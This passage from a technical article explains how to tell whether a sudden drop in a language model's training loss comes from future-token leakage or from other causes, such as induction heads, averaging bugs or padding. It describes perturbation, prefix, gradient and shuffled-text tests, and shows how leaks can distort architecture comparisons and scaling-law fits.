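Models sometimes learn a skill suddenly, without any change in settings. The best-known case in language models is the formation of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied their formation in 34 transformers. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text and "Ada" appears again later, an induction head attends to the token that followed the first "Ada" and raises the probability of "Lovelace". This depends on a head in an earlier layer that marks each position with the token before it, so one-layer models do not form induction heads.

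Olsson and colleagues measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This difference grew abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed constant. The training loss showed a visible bump in the same period.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the timing depends on the training settings. With $B$ sequences in a batch and $C$ tokens in a sequence, induction heads begin to form after about

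$$U = \frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

updates. The number of tokens this formula predicts had a correlation of 0.986 with the number they observed, in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference. For batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. A drop at step 50,000 of such a run would need another explanation.

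If the timing fits, the investigator can test the checkpoints from before and after the drop on a random string of tokens repeated once. Induction heads should make the later checkpoint much better at predicting the second copy.

Smaller experiments show that training loss can drop sharply without a leak. Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, trained a four-layer model to fill in missing entries of 7-by-7 matrices whose rows and columns followed a simple hidden pattern. The loss stayed on a plateau until about step 15,000 and then dropped suddenly, although the learning rate was constant. Every step used newly generated matrices, so the model couldn't have memorised them. Before the drop, the model copied the visible entries and predicted roughly zero for the missing ones, and disabling its attention heads didn't change its error on the missing entries. After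 the drop, disabling them raised this error from 0.013 to 0.218, about its level on the plateau, so the model had learned to use attention to predict the missing entries.

Here the model could see entries on both sides of a gap, and the loss was a squared error, so this was not next-token prediction. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) found the same sudden drop in a one-layer transformer with a causal mask, trained to add neighbouring numbers in a list. Training and test loss were nearly identical. The attention weights began shifting towards the right numbers while the loss was still almost flat. When Gopalani and Hu artificially increased the weights on those numbers, the plateau ended sooner.

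A model also has to learn to use leaked information, so gradual progress inside the model before a drop does not rule out a leak. The positions the model has learned to use are better evidence. In the addition task, it used the earlier numbers that it needed for the sum.

These models had one narrow task, so learning it changed the whole curve. A language model learns a huge number of patterns at different times. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed the losses of individual tokens in fixed validation texts, using more than 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens. The loss on a typical token stayed high, dropped over a short period and then levelled off. They described the loss on token $i$ at step $s$ with an S-shaped curve:

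$$\ell_i(s) \approx \ell_i^{\text{after}} + \frac{\Delta_i}{1+e^{\lambda_i(s-\tau_i)}}$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the size of the drop, $\lambda_i$ its steepness and $\tau_i$ the step at its centre. The average of these fitted curves closely matched the smooth validation curve. Drops were common early in training and became progressively rarer, which explains why the average falls quickly at first and then slowly.

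The drops for a given token came at similar times in runs with different random seeds, so they are not just noise. But the drops for different tokens are spread over the whole run, and a sharp drop in the average loss needs many of them at once. If the loss on each affected token falls by 2 nats, 5% of all tokens have to improve together to lower the average by 0.1 nats. A sudden drop late in pretraining therefore suggests a common cause, such as a lower learning rate, a widely useful new skill or a leak.

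Comparing token losses before and after the drop can help show whether induction heads or a leak caused it. Induction heads should mostly lower the loss on repeated phrases, while a leak of future tokens could also lower it on the first mention of an unusual name.

Developers can also deliberately make many drops happen at the same time. Wang, Yang and colleagues estimated when a small model would learn each token, then gave more weight to texts with many tokens the model was about to learn. Training loss fell faster, and validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original data. A steeper loss curve after a change in data selection can therefore reflect a real improvement.

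### Changes in how the software averages the loss

The reported loss can also change because the software computes the average differently. A common bug averages the loss within each small group of examples and then averages the results, regardless of how many tokens each group has. If one group has 100 tokens with an average loss of 3.0 nats and another has 900 with an average of 2.0, the bug gives 2.5 instead of the correct per-token average of 2.1. Fixing it would lower the reported loss by 0.4 nats without changing the model.

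*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that the bug is harmless in ordinary pretraining, where every group is full and has the same number of tokens. It matters in fine-tuning, where examples vary in length, and there it also affects what the model learns, because tokens in short examples get more weight. The *Tulu 3* (2024) team, which developed a family of open fine-tuned models, noticed this kind of fault when models trained with their code did worse than models trained elsewhere. They fixed it by adding up the token losses instead of averaging them.

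Padding, the filler that brings short sequences up to a common length, can also lower the average loss. If a quarter of the positions are padding that the model predicts perfectly, and the software includes them in the average, a true loss of 2.25 nats appears as 1.69.

Averaging can also change the model enough to make an unrelated method look good. Song, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Length-Based Training*, trained 87-million-parameter models on speech that a program called Mimi had converted into tokens. In the first epoch, some runs grouped examples of similar length into the same batch, while others shuffled them. The usual batch-mean loss divides each batch's total by its number of tokens, so a token in a batch of short examples has more influence. With grouping, tokens in the shortest examples got almost three times the weight of those in the longest. Song and colleagues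 repeated the comparison with a token-balanced loss, which divides every batch's total by the same constant. They ran each combination with eight random seeds:

| Loss used in training | Perplexity, shuffled | Perplexity, grouped by length | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-mean | 31.857 | 31.682 | −0.175 |
| Token-balanced | 31.856 | 31.880 | +0.024 (not significant) |

The gain under the batch-mean loss is only about 0.006 nats, but without the second row it would look like a benefit of grouping. The perplexities count every token equally and come from the same held-out speech, so the grouped models did predict slightly better. The gain seems to have come from the changed weights. Consistent with this, two other speech tokenizers, whose examples varied much less in length, showed no significant gain from grouping. Some shuffled runs also stopped earlier than the grouped ones, which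 may have contributed a little.

A change in reporting affects the loss on the next batch, before the weights have had time to change. A new leak usually takes longer to lower the loss. To check, the investigator can score checkpoints from before and after the drop with the same program on the same text, dividing the total loss by the number of real tokens. If the two losses match, only the reporting has changed.

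### Predictions that start from a correct prefix

Even a correctly averaged loss from a model with no leak can overstate what the model can do. In pretraining, the model predicts each token from the real text before it, even if its earlier predictions were wrong. This is called teacher forcing. When it generates text, the model continues from its own output, including any mistakes. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) makes the same distinction between checking single predictions on correct prefixes and judging the final answer after the model has generated all the steps.

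Small losses per token add up over a long answer. If the average loss is $\ell$ nats, the probability that the model writes a particular text of $T$ tokens, choosing each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, is

$$P = e^{-T\ell}$$

At a loss of 0.01, the model gives the correct token a probability of about 99% on average. Over 200 tokens, the probability of getting every one right is $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. This matters most in tasks such as long calculations, where one wrong digit can make the rest wrong. Ordinary prose has many acceptable continuations, so departing from the original text is often harmless.

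The loss also doesn't directly measure how a model performs after making a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more errors when their context contains their own earlier errors. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context improved performance, though a shorter context may also help by removing distractions. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises tests of this effect on models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models also showed the effect, but it disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

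How much accumulated errors matter depends on the task. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) cites evidence that they may have little effect on text models. But in the paper's experiments on cleaning up noisy speech, all quality measures fell considerably when the model had to continue from its own predictions.

A lower loss does not always mean more correct predictions either, even on correct prefixes. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a confident model can have a lower perplexity than a more accurate but less confident one. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and one model always gives the right answer a probability of 0.51. If it picks the likelier answer, it is always right, but its loss is 0.67 nats. Another model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions out of ten and 0.10 on the tenth. It is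 right 90% of the time, and its loss is 0.24 nats.

Low loss combined with poor writing is therefore not enough to show a leak. To test for one, the investigator has to keep the correct prefix and remove only the later tokens. If there is no leak, the loss will stay the same apart from rounding error.

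## Tests that confirm or rule out a leak

An investigator has to run an experiment to confirm a leak. One test is to change the text or the model and measure the loss again, which shows how much the leak lowers the loss. Another is to change an input and compare the outputs, which shows whether information can leak, even if the model has not yet learned to use it.

### Two opposite uses of shuffling

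Shuffling can break a suspected leakage channel while leaving the text readable. If the loss then returns to its normal level, the drop probably depended on that channel. Wang and colleagues tested expert-choice routing this way by shuffling tokens between routing pools.

Shuffling can also destroy the patterns a language model is supposed to learn while leaving the channel intact. In randomly ordered text, earlier tokens reveal very little about the next one, so a real improvement should disappear. The gain from a leak that passes on the next token itself should remain, because such a leak works in any order. A gain that disappears in this test suggests a real improvement, whereas one that disappears when the investigator breaks the channel suggests a leak.

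The investigator has to guess where a leakage channel is in order to break it. Breaking it may also worsen the model's performance for other reasons, especially if the model trained with the channel and loses it only at evaluation. Retraining without the channel avoids this problem but requires another training run.

A quicker test requires neither a guess nor retraining. The investigator shuffles the second half of a text and checks whether the loss on the first half changes. Kim and colleagues planted 96 leaks in four models, and the test missed 25 of them. In 24 of those cases, each position had access to only one token ahead. The last scored prediction was for the token just before the shuffled half, and the position making it had access to nothing beyond that token, so shuffling left the loss exactly the same. Scoring one more prediction, against the original first token of the second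 half, would have included a position with access to the first shuffled token.

### Scrambled text and test-time training

In test-time training, some of a model's weights keep updating as it processes text. *When to Ponder* (Sim, 2025) added a layer trained this way to frozen GPT-2 models. The software splits the text into 512-token chunks and measures the layer's error in reconstructing one set of internal vectors from another. If the error is high, the software takes a gradient step on the layer's weights and runs the chunk again with the new weights. This lowered the smallest model's loss on Python code by 14.9%, from 2.324 to 1.977 nats.

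A layer that learns from the text the model is about to be scored on is an obvious place for a leak. Sim therefore randomly shuffled the tokens within each sequence. The loss was 6.382 without the layer's updates and 6.329 with them, a reduction of only 0.8%. Sim concluded that the method relies on real sequential patterns.

The percentages slightly overstate the contrast, because the loss on shuffled text is much higher. In nats, the gain fell from 0.347 to 0.053, about 15% of its original size. The remaining gain does not have to come from a leak, because names recur within a program and the layer can learn from the first part of a shuffled file which names are common in it.

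The result makes it unlikely that the layer passes on the next token directly, because that would have made the loss on shuffled text far lower. But the test could miss a leak that works only on ordered text. Suppose a program uses the same unusual phrase at the start and end of a chunk. If the weight update uses the whole chunk, the new weights could help the model predict the first occurrence with information from the last. Shuffling breaks up the phrase, so this gain would disappear along with the legitimate ones.

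The test could also miss a narrow leak that is useful only in context. For example, a hint that distinguishes "tea" from "coffee" helps after "She drank", where both are likely, but hardly helps after a random string of words.

The paper's description does not fully rule out the first of these problems. Sim states that a causal mask limits each position to gradients from itself and earlier positions. However, the software processes the whole chunk before deciding whether to update, then scores that same chunk with the updated weights. The decision carries one bit per 512 tokens, or about 0.002 bits per token, which is too little to explain the gain. The updated weights could carry far more information if the mask does not fully cover the gradient step.

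Sim says that when the model generates text, an update would affect only later tokens. Measuring the loss under that rule would be more realistic, but some of the gain could disappear even without a leak, because each update would improve predictions on less text. A cleaner test would be to replace the second half of a chunk and check whether the loss on the first half changes.

### Shuffled targets

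*Kan Extension Transformers* (Mahadevan, 2026) describes a related test for models that mix information between neighbouring positions. The experimenter shuffles the target tokens within a batch, trains the model briefly and checks whether perplexity stays "sensible" or collapses. In models deliberately given access to later positions, perplexity fell towards 1 even with shuffled targets.

"Sensible" needs a number. If the targets are in random order, the context is useless and the best a model without a leak can do is predict each token in proportion to its frequency. With $p_v$ for the frequency of token $v$, its loss is

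$$L = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

For a toy vocabulary of four tokens with frequencies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, this gives 1.21 nats, or a perplexity of 3.4. Real vocabularies give much higher values. As a rough rule, the $k$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/k$. If a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens followed this rule, the loss would be about 7.6 nats and the perplexity about 1,900.

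A perplexity of 150 on shuffled targets would be strong evidence of a leak, even though Mahadevan's ordinary causal models had perplexities between 124 and 233 on normal text. The paper does not give the perplexity expected on shuffled targets without a leak, so an experimenter would need to calculate it from the token counts. Training a model with all its inputs set to zero should give about the same figure.

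The test can also miss a leak if the experimenter shuffles only the targets. A model without a causal mask reads the next token from its input, which still contains the original token. That token is no longer the right answer, so the leaky model does no better than any other. Mahadevan mentions only the targets, but a perplexity near 1 suggests that the shuffled answers reached the model somehow.

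A safer procedure is to shuffle the tokens across the whole corpus and then build both inputs and targets from the result. This also catches a missing label shift, because copying the input works just as well on shuffled text. If the tokens are shuffled only within a small batch that is mostly about one subject, the inputs reveal which words are common in it, and a model without a leak can do slightly better than the corpus frequencies allow. The final loss should be measured on freshly shuffled held-out text, so that memorisation cannot lower it.

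A leaky model can still pass the shuffled-target test. In Mahadevan's "predict-detach" models, each position guesses the next token, and neighbouring positions receive that guess as extra input. The software "detaches" the guess, so no gradient flows back through it. Mahadevan reported that perplexity stayed high for such models on shuffled targets. Yet on normal text from Penn Treebank, a small newspaper corpus, one of them reached a perplexity of 1.05, compared with 124 for an ordinary transformer. A control model with direct access to later positions also scored 1.05.

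A revised version of the paper explains that detaching is not enough, because a guess made at a later position depends on tokens that should be hidden from earlier positions. In "She moved to New York", the model guesses "York" at the position of "New". If that guess is available at the position of "to", where the model has to predict "New", the model can infer "New" from "York".

This may also be why the shuffled-target test missed the leak, which depends on patterns that shuffling destroys. When the targets are random, the model learns to make the same guess at every position, based only on token frequencies, so the guess no longer reveals anything about the preceding token.

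Mahadevan also trained a version that blocked the leak by giving each position only the guess from the position before it. Its perplexity on Penn Treebank was 126, so almost all of the gain had come from later positions.

### Direct tests on a small example

Direct tests compare the model's outputs instead of its loss. For example, a toy layer might receive one number at each of four positions and subtract the mean of all four from each number. This layer leaks because the mean includes later positions. Subtracting the mean of only the numbers so far fixes the leak.

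| Input | Outputs with the whole-sequence mean | Outputs with the running mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 6 | −2, −1, 0, 3 | 0, 0.5, 1, 3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 10 | −3, −2, −1, 6 | 0, 0.5, 1, 6 |
| 1, 2, 3 | −1, 0, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 |

The perturbation test changes a later token and checks whether the earlier outputs change. Changing the last number from 6 to 10 shifts all three earlier outputs of the leaky layer but none of the repaired layer's. The prefix test runs the first three numbers alone and compares the outputs with the first three from the full run. Only the repaired layer gives the same values in both runs.

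The gradient test measures how much an output would change if a later input changed slightly. The derivative of the first output with respect to the last input is −1/4 in the leaky layer and zero in the repaired layer.

The cross-batch test changes another sequence in the same batch. Both layers pass because neither uses other sequences. A layer that subtracted the mean of the whole batch would fail.

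### Changing later tokens

The perturbation test can also locate a leak if the investigator records the output of every layer. The leak enters at the first layer where the output at earlier positions changes. Kim and colleagues planted 192 leaks in eight public models, and this method found the right layer every time. Checking the attention mask settings found none of the leaks, because the masks were still correct. The test needs only two forward passes, which took half a second or less for a model with 135 million parameters on an ordinary processor.

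A model that passes a leak test may still leak under conditions the test didn't cover. Kim and colleagues first used sequences of 48 tokens. With longer sequences, they found a real leak in two released models, Zamba2-1.2B and Nemotron-H-8B. These models process text in chunks of 256 and 128 tokens, respectively, and carry a summary from each chunk to later ones. The code added up the summaries along the wrong axis, which let information from later chunks reach earlier positions. A 48-token sequence fits in one chunk, so the first test could not detect the leak. Correcting the faulty lines reduced the changes at earlier positions to exactly zero.

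The faulty code is a slower version that runs when certain optional software is missing. Kim and colleagues did not test the fast version. If the developers trained with the fast version and it did not have the bug, this leak was absent during training and could not have lowered the models' training loss.

Leaks through discrete selection are harder to find because most changes to a later token may not alter any earlier position's selection. If only 1% of changes expose the leak, 100 independent trials will miss it 37% of the time, while 500 will miss it less than 1% of the time. Replacing every token after a position usually exposes the leak more often than replacing just one. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) uses this form of the test. Repeating the test at many positions also helps catch errors that occur only at the edges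 of blocks.

A model can also pass because the test is not working. Kim and colleagues found no change at any layer in three Falcon-H1 models, even after planting leaks in them. The models had loaded incorrectly and gave the same output whatever the input. A planted leak is therefore a useful control, since a pass is trustworthy only if the test detects the planted leak.

A test on a newly initialised model can miss a leak. Developers often add a new component behind a gate that starts closed, so it has no effect at first. *Attention is Just Another Name for Coupling?* (2026) points out that a test with the gate closed would miss a bug whose effect depends on how far the gate is open. The investigator can open the gate by hand or test a checkpoint from after the drop in loss.

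### Prefixes and other sequences

The perturbation test keeps the length of the text fixed, so it misses leaks that depend on length. For instance, if the software numbered positions from the end of the text, the model could use those numbers to predict when the text was about to stop. A prefix test detects this leak because it removes the later positions. It is also closer to how the model generates text.

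The prefix test is more prone to false alarms because changing the input length can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. Kim and colleagues saw this in a related check that compared a full pass with running the model one token at a time while reusing stored results. For a model without a leak, the two runs differed by 0.000185, above their threshold of 0.0001, while planted leaks caused differences of around 10.

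Neither test detects a missing label shift. The simplest check for that is to decode a few inputs and targets back into text and read them.

Karpathy's *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) describes a common bug that causes leaks between sequences, in which the programmer rearranges an array of numbers incorrectly and mixes data from different examples in a batch. The model usually still trains reasonably well because it learns to ignore the other examples. The code library *neural net checklist* includes two tests for this bug, one comparing outputs and one using gradients. According to the library, models with batch normalisation fail the output test even without the bug.

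A failed cross-batch test shows that sequences affect one another, but that effect doesn't always lower the loss. For example, expert-choice routing with shuffled pools fails the test even though it leaks almost no information about the next token.

### What a gradient test can miss

Karpathy's guide also suggests using gradients to trace dependencies. The programmer replaces the loss with something trivial, such as the sum of the outputs for one example, and runs the gradient calculation back to the inputs. Only that example's inputs should have a non-zero gradient. The same method can check that a language model's output at one position does not depend on later tokens. For position $t$, the test computes

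$$\Gamma(t) = \max_{j>t}\left|\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial e_j}\right|$$

where $z_t$ is a single number calculated from the output at $t$, and $e_j$ is the vector that represents token $j$ at the input. A model without a leak gives exactly zero. One backward pass checks every later token at once, and the investigator does not have to choose a replacement.

In a comparison by Kim and colleagues, the gradient test and their own method both found and located all 96 planted leaks. But none of those leaks involved a discrete choice such as expert selection, where gradients are least reliable.

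In the four-word expert choice example, raising the score of "tea" from 0.3 to 0.301 does not change the output at "drank", so the gradient is zero. Yet replacing "tea" with "coffee" pushes "drank" out of the expert's selection. The gradient test misses this leak because it measures only the effect of tiny changes, and the leak appears when a score crosses the cutoff.

Gradient tests also miss leaks through detached values, because detaching sets the gradient to zero without stopping the information. Mahadevan's predict-detach models could therefore pass a gradient test that checked only for dependence through the detached guesses. Some specialised operations have no working gradient at all.

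The choice of $z_t$ can also hide a leak. The model's output probabilities always add up to 1, so if $z_t$ is their sum, its gradient is zero even when there is a leak. Using logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, usually avoids this problem. A sum with random weights is safer still, because changes in different outputs are unlikely to cancel.

A non-zero gradient from a later token is strong evidence of a path. Finding a zero gradient cannot replace a perturbation test, because it is weaker evidence that no path exists.

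### Running the tests in training mode

Training and evaluation often use different code. Sun and colleagues' expert choice models, for example, switched to fixed cutoffs for evaluation. A perturbation test in that mode would find no leak in the routing, even though a leak may have lowered the training loss.

Kim and colleagues ran their tests only in evaluation mode and list this as a limitation. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* repeats its perturbation test in training mode, before the model writes any pending changes to its memory.

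In training mode, many models use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, so two runs on the same input give different outputs. The investigator can set dropout to zero while leaving everything else in training mode, or use the same random seed for both runs. A forward pass in training mode may also update running averages, so each run should start from the same saved state.

The test should also match the suspicious run in details such as sequence length, batch size, number of processors and any fast versions of the code. The leak that He and colleagues found in image models depended on how the software divided each batch among processors, so a test on one image at a time would not have reproduced it.

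Comparing training and evaluation modes also helps explain the loss curves. A leak that exists only in training mode can open a gap between training and held-out loss, but a leak in both modes may not.

### Separating a leak from numerical noise

Rounding errors can make two outputs differ slightly even without a leak. Running the same input twice measures how much the outputs vary when nothing has changed. The threshold for detecting a leak should be above that level.

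Khadangi (2026) followed this procedure in *Going Deeper With Memories* for a byte-level model that repeatedly merges neighbouring positions in pairs and later expands them again. The vector for a pair contains information from both positions, so giving it to the first position would reveal the second. The model therefore gives the first position a vector from the previous pair. When Khadangi changed later bytes, earlier positions changed by at most about 0.000005, below the threshold of 0.00001 set for the test, compared with 5.47 at the positions that were supposed to change.

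Repeating the same input may not reveal all the rounding error, because a different input can change how the computer rounds. Kim and colleagues found differences of about 0.00001 in two models that gave identical results when they repeated an input. They then added increasing amounts of noise to a later token's input vector. In Zamba2, the effect on earlier positions grew about 300-fold as the noise increased from 0.0001 to 1. In the other two models, the effect never rose above about 0.000015, so Kim and colleagues attributed it to rounding.

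This method needs care in models that make discrete choices, because a real leak can also have an effect that jumps once and then stays flat. In Jamba, one of the two models that Kim and colleagues cleared, the effect was zero for small amounts of noise and about 0.000015 for the two largest. That shape alone would not rule out a discrete leak. The tiny size is better evidence against one, since switching experts would normally have a much larger effect.

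The size of the change also limits how much a leak can lower the loss. If $z_v$ is the logit for token $v$, the log-probability of the correct token $y$ is

$$\ln p_y = z_y - \ln\sum_v e^{z_v}$$

The loss on a token is the log-sum-exp of the logits minus the correct token's logit. If replacing the later tokens changes every logit by at most $\delta$, each of these two terms changes by at most $\delta$, so the loss changes by at most $2\delta$. A predictor that always sees the same filler text after the current position has no leak, so the original model's loss can be at most $2\delta$ lower than that predictor's. If the logits change by at most 0.000015, this bound is 0.00003 nats, far too little to explain a suspicious drop.

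The limit applies to one set of weights. A leak with a tiny effect at the start of training may have a much larger one after the model has learned to use it, so the investigator should repeat the measurement on a checkpoint saved after the drop.

### An order of work

Before testing for future tokens, the investigator can do the quickest checks, which are reading the decoded inputs and targets and measuring the loss of an untrained model. That loss should be near the logarithm of the vocabulary size, or 10.8 nats for 50,000 tokens. A much lower value suggests an averaging error, such as counting padding positions as zero loss.

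If a direct test finds a path for leakage, the next step is to measure how much it lowers the loss by comparing the loss on the same tokens with real and replaced continuations. If the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.5 nats across tokens, 10,000 independent measurements give an average accurate to about 0.005 nats. That is enough to detect a leak that lowers the loss by 0.035 nats, and it takes very little compute compared with a pretraining run.

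| Step | Cost | What a pass rules out | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read decoded inputs and targets; check the starting loss | Minutes | Most shift errors and large averaging errors | A bug in the data preparation or reporting |
| Change later tokens in training mode, with a planted leak as a control | Seconds to minutes | Dependence on later tokens under the tested conditions | Later tokens affect earlier outputs, but perhaps not the loss |
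| Change another sequence in the batch | Seconds to minutes | Mixing between sequences under the tested conditions | Sequences affect one another, but the answer may not leak |
| Run prefixes alone | Minutes | Dependence on the length of the text, as well as on later tokens | A leak, rounding, or a rule that works differently on short texts |
| Check gradients | One backward pass per position tested | Smooth dependence on later tokens, but not discrete selection or detached values | A path, and often the layer where it starts |
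| Compare losses with real and replaced continuations | Thousands of forward passes | A gain from later tokens larger than the measurement error | The model is using the leak, and the difference estimates how much |
| Search for duplicated text and test on new text | Hours to days | Copies that the search can recognise | Data leakage may explain the drop |
| Retrain without the channel, or on shuffled text | At least one training run | Depends on the test: a gain from the removed channel, or a leak that works in any order | The gain depended on the channel, or the model is reading the answer |

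If the model passes the direct tests under the same conditions as the suspicious run, future token leakage is unlikely, and checking for duplicated data is a better use of time than retraining. If it fails them and the continuation test shows a gain about as large as the drop, retraining may not be necessary to explain the drop. Retraining is most useful when blocking the leak also changes something else, such as how evenly tokens are distributed among the experts. The retrained model should be large enough to show the original drop.

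## How leaked loss distorts comparisons between architectures and training methods

Researchers often choose between two architectures or training methods because one has a slightly lower loss, and the difference can be a few hundredths or even thousandths of a nat. If one of the models has a leak, the leak can easily lower its loss by more than the difference the comparison was meant to measure.

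### The size of a leak next to published gains

A publishable gain can be small. The balancing method of Wang and colleagues lowered the loss by only about 0.006 nats in both of their main models, which had one billion and three billion parameters. In a different model, with two billion parameters, they saw a 10% drop in loss with expert choice and small pools. As an illustration, the same percentage drop would take about 0.225 nats off the one-billion-parameter model's loss of 2.25, which is about 36 times the gain from the balancing method. That model's perplexity would then appear to be 7.6, better than the 7.92 of the three-billion-parameter model, which was trained on twice as many tokens.

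A much smaller leak could still decide the comparison. Over a 2,048-token sequence, 0.006 nats per token adds up to about 19 bits. In the earlier example with 16 experts, nine layers and 16-bit cutoffs, a pool of 8,192 tokens could leak up to 576 bits over the same stretch of text. Wang and colleagues saw no abnormal drop with a pool that large, but a 19-bit leak would be too small to see on a training curve. A normal-looking curve therefore doesn't rule out a leak large enough to account for a difference of this size.

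Some of their design choices are based on even smaller differences. In one variant, they changed each expert's bias in proportion to its load error instead of by a fixed step. This spread the load slightly more evenly, but its best perplexity was 9.51, compared with 9.50 for the fixed step. Multiplying the scores by a bias, rather than adding one, gave a best perplexity of 9.52.

| Comparison | Difference (nats per token) | Leak of the same size (bits per 2,048 tokens) |
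|---|---|---|
| Fixed-step or proportional bias updates | 0.001 | 3 |
| Loss-free balancing or the usual penalty | 0.006 | 19 |
| Expert threshold routing or token choice | 0.067 | 200 |
| Illustrative 10% leak | 0.225 | 665 |

The third row is the gain that Sun and colleagues reported for their 2.4-billion-parameter model, which they equate to reaching the same loss with 1.6 times fewer training tokens. This gain is large by the standards of the field, and slightly more than the 0.064 nats that separated their token-choice model from a dense one (a model without separate experts). But a 10% leak in the token-choice model would lower its loss by 0.27 nats, four times as much.

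Differences of a few thousandths of a nat are unreliable even without a leak. In Sun and colleagues' smaller models, loss-free balancing gave a loss 0.006 nats higher than the usual penalty did, whereas Wang and colleagues found it lower by the same amount. The two groups used different models, data and step sizes, so this isn't a failed replication. But if the set-up alone can reverse a result of this size, a leak of the same size would be very hard to notice.

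### Validation with the same leak

Wang and colleagues left expert choice out of their baselines because it leaks future tokens. They judged their models by perplexity on validation text held out from the training corpus, but the leak would have distorted that measure too, because validation normally runs the same leaking computation.

With a 10% leak, expert choice would have beaten the paper's own method by more than 0.2 nats on text neither model had seen. Adding more validation text or repeating the run with other random seeds would only have given a more precise estimate of the leaked loss.

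Leaving the method out avoided a false comparison, but it also left open whether expert choice has a real advantage apart from the leak.

Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for a clean loss because they are noisy. Sun and colleagues' three small token-choice models had losses within 0.006 nats of each other, but their scores on the CORE collection of language tasks ranged from 15.9 to 18.0, and the model with the lowest loss had the lowest score. This much noise would hide the effects of most architectural changes and most leaks.

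### Scoring every model causally

Sun and colleagues evaluated their expert choice models with fixed cutoffs, so every model in the comparison had to predict without later tokens. This was more useful than excluding the expert choice models.

The model with a pool of about 2,000 tokens had a training loss of 2.874, lower than the evaluation loss of 2.893 for plain token choice. Under causal scoring, its loss was 2.910, which is higher than plain token choice. The first comparison is slightly inexact because it sets a training loss against an evaluation loss, but a researcher who looked only at training curves could easily have picked the wrong model.

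The reversal does not prove that the 2k model had a leak, because the change from quotas to cutoffs could account for much of the gap. The cause hardly matters to someone choosing a model to generate text, since the model will have to work without the rest of the pool either way.

The models with larger pools kept an advantage of about 0.05 nats over token choice. At 2.4 billion parameters, expert choice with a pool of about 256,000 tokens reached a loss of 2.621, against 2.687 for token choice, and scored 24.98 on CORE against 22.31. So expert choice, which Wang and colleagues excluded, seems to have a real advantage, at least in these models, of about eight times the gain they reported for their own method.

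Causal scoring can underrate a design. A model trained with a leak may have used some of its capacity to exploit it, and causal scoring also runs the model under a rule it never trained with. The fair test of whether the architecture would be good without the leak is to train it causally from the start. Expert threshold routing comes close to that test because it uses fixed cutoffs for most of training. Its loss almost matched that of expert choice with large pools, so switching rules at evaluation raises loss very little when pools are large.

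The comparison also has to keep computation equal. If the fixed cutoffs are slightly too low for the evaluation text, the model uses more experts per token and may get a lower loss because of the extra computation. Reporting the average number of experts per token next to the loss would show whether computation was equal. The average has to cover whole sequences because computation varies within them. On the first token of a sequence, Sun and colleagues' 2k model used about ten experts, summed over its layers, while expert threshold routing used about two.

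### Scaling laws and hyperparameter searches

Developers usually compare designs by training a series of smaller models, fitting a formula to their losses and extrapolating to full size. If a leak lowers every loss by the same amount, it changes only the constant $E$ in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. The predicted loss is then too low by that amount, but the exponents are still correct.

A leak that grows with model size does more damage. Such a leak is plausible, since Clark and colleagues at DeepMind suspected that only their larger models had learned to exploit a leak through balanced assignment. The table below assumes a leak that is zero at 100 million parameters and grows by 0.05 nats with each tenfold increase in size. It takes the true penalty for a finite model, $482/N^{0.348}$, from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit and holds the amount of training data constant.

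| Parameters | True size penalty (nats) | Assumed leak (nats) | Apparent size penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.793 | 0 | 0.793 |
| 1 billion | 0.356 | 0.05 | 0.306 |
| 10 billion | 0.160 | 0.10 | 0.060 |

A curve of the same form passes exactly through the three apparent values, so the leak can't be detected from the quality of the fit. The curve's exponent is 0.296 instead of 0.348, and its floor is 0.19 nats too low. For a model with 100 billion parameters, it predicts a loss about 0.14 nats below the true one. Even an infinitely large model trained on this much data could not reach that loss under the true formula.

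The wrong exponent also affects how a developer divides a computing budget. Training computation is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest where

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

and substituting $D \propto C/N$ gives a best model size of

$$N^{*} \propto C^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

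With the refit's $\beta$ of 0.366, the exponent on $C$ is 0.51 if $\alpha$ is 0.348 and 0.55 if it is 0.296. After a thousandfold increase in computation, the developer using 0.55 instead of 0.51 would choose a model about a third too large and train it on too few tokens.

Pool size can distort the scaling curve in either direction, because the limit on the leak shrinks as the pool grows. If the pool is the whole training batch and developers use larger batches for larger models, the leak shrinks with scale, and a design that looked excellent in small trials loses its advantage in the full run. If each processor ranks only its own tokens, larger models may leave memory for fewer tokens on each processor, so the pool shrinks and the leak grows. The same routing code could produce either result, depending on how the software divides the batch.

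A hyperparameter search, which tries many settings and keeps the best, can also select a setting because it leaks information. If Wang and colleagues had searched their three pool sizes for the lowest training loss, the search would have chosen 512 tokens, the setting with the leak.

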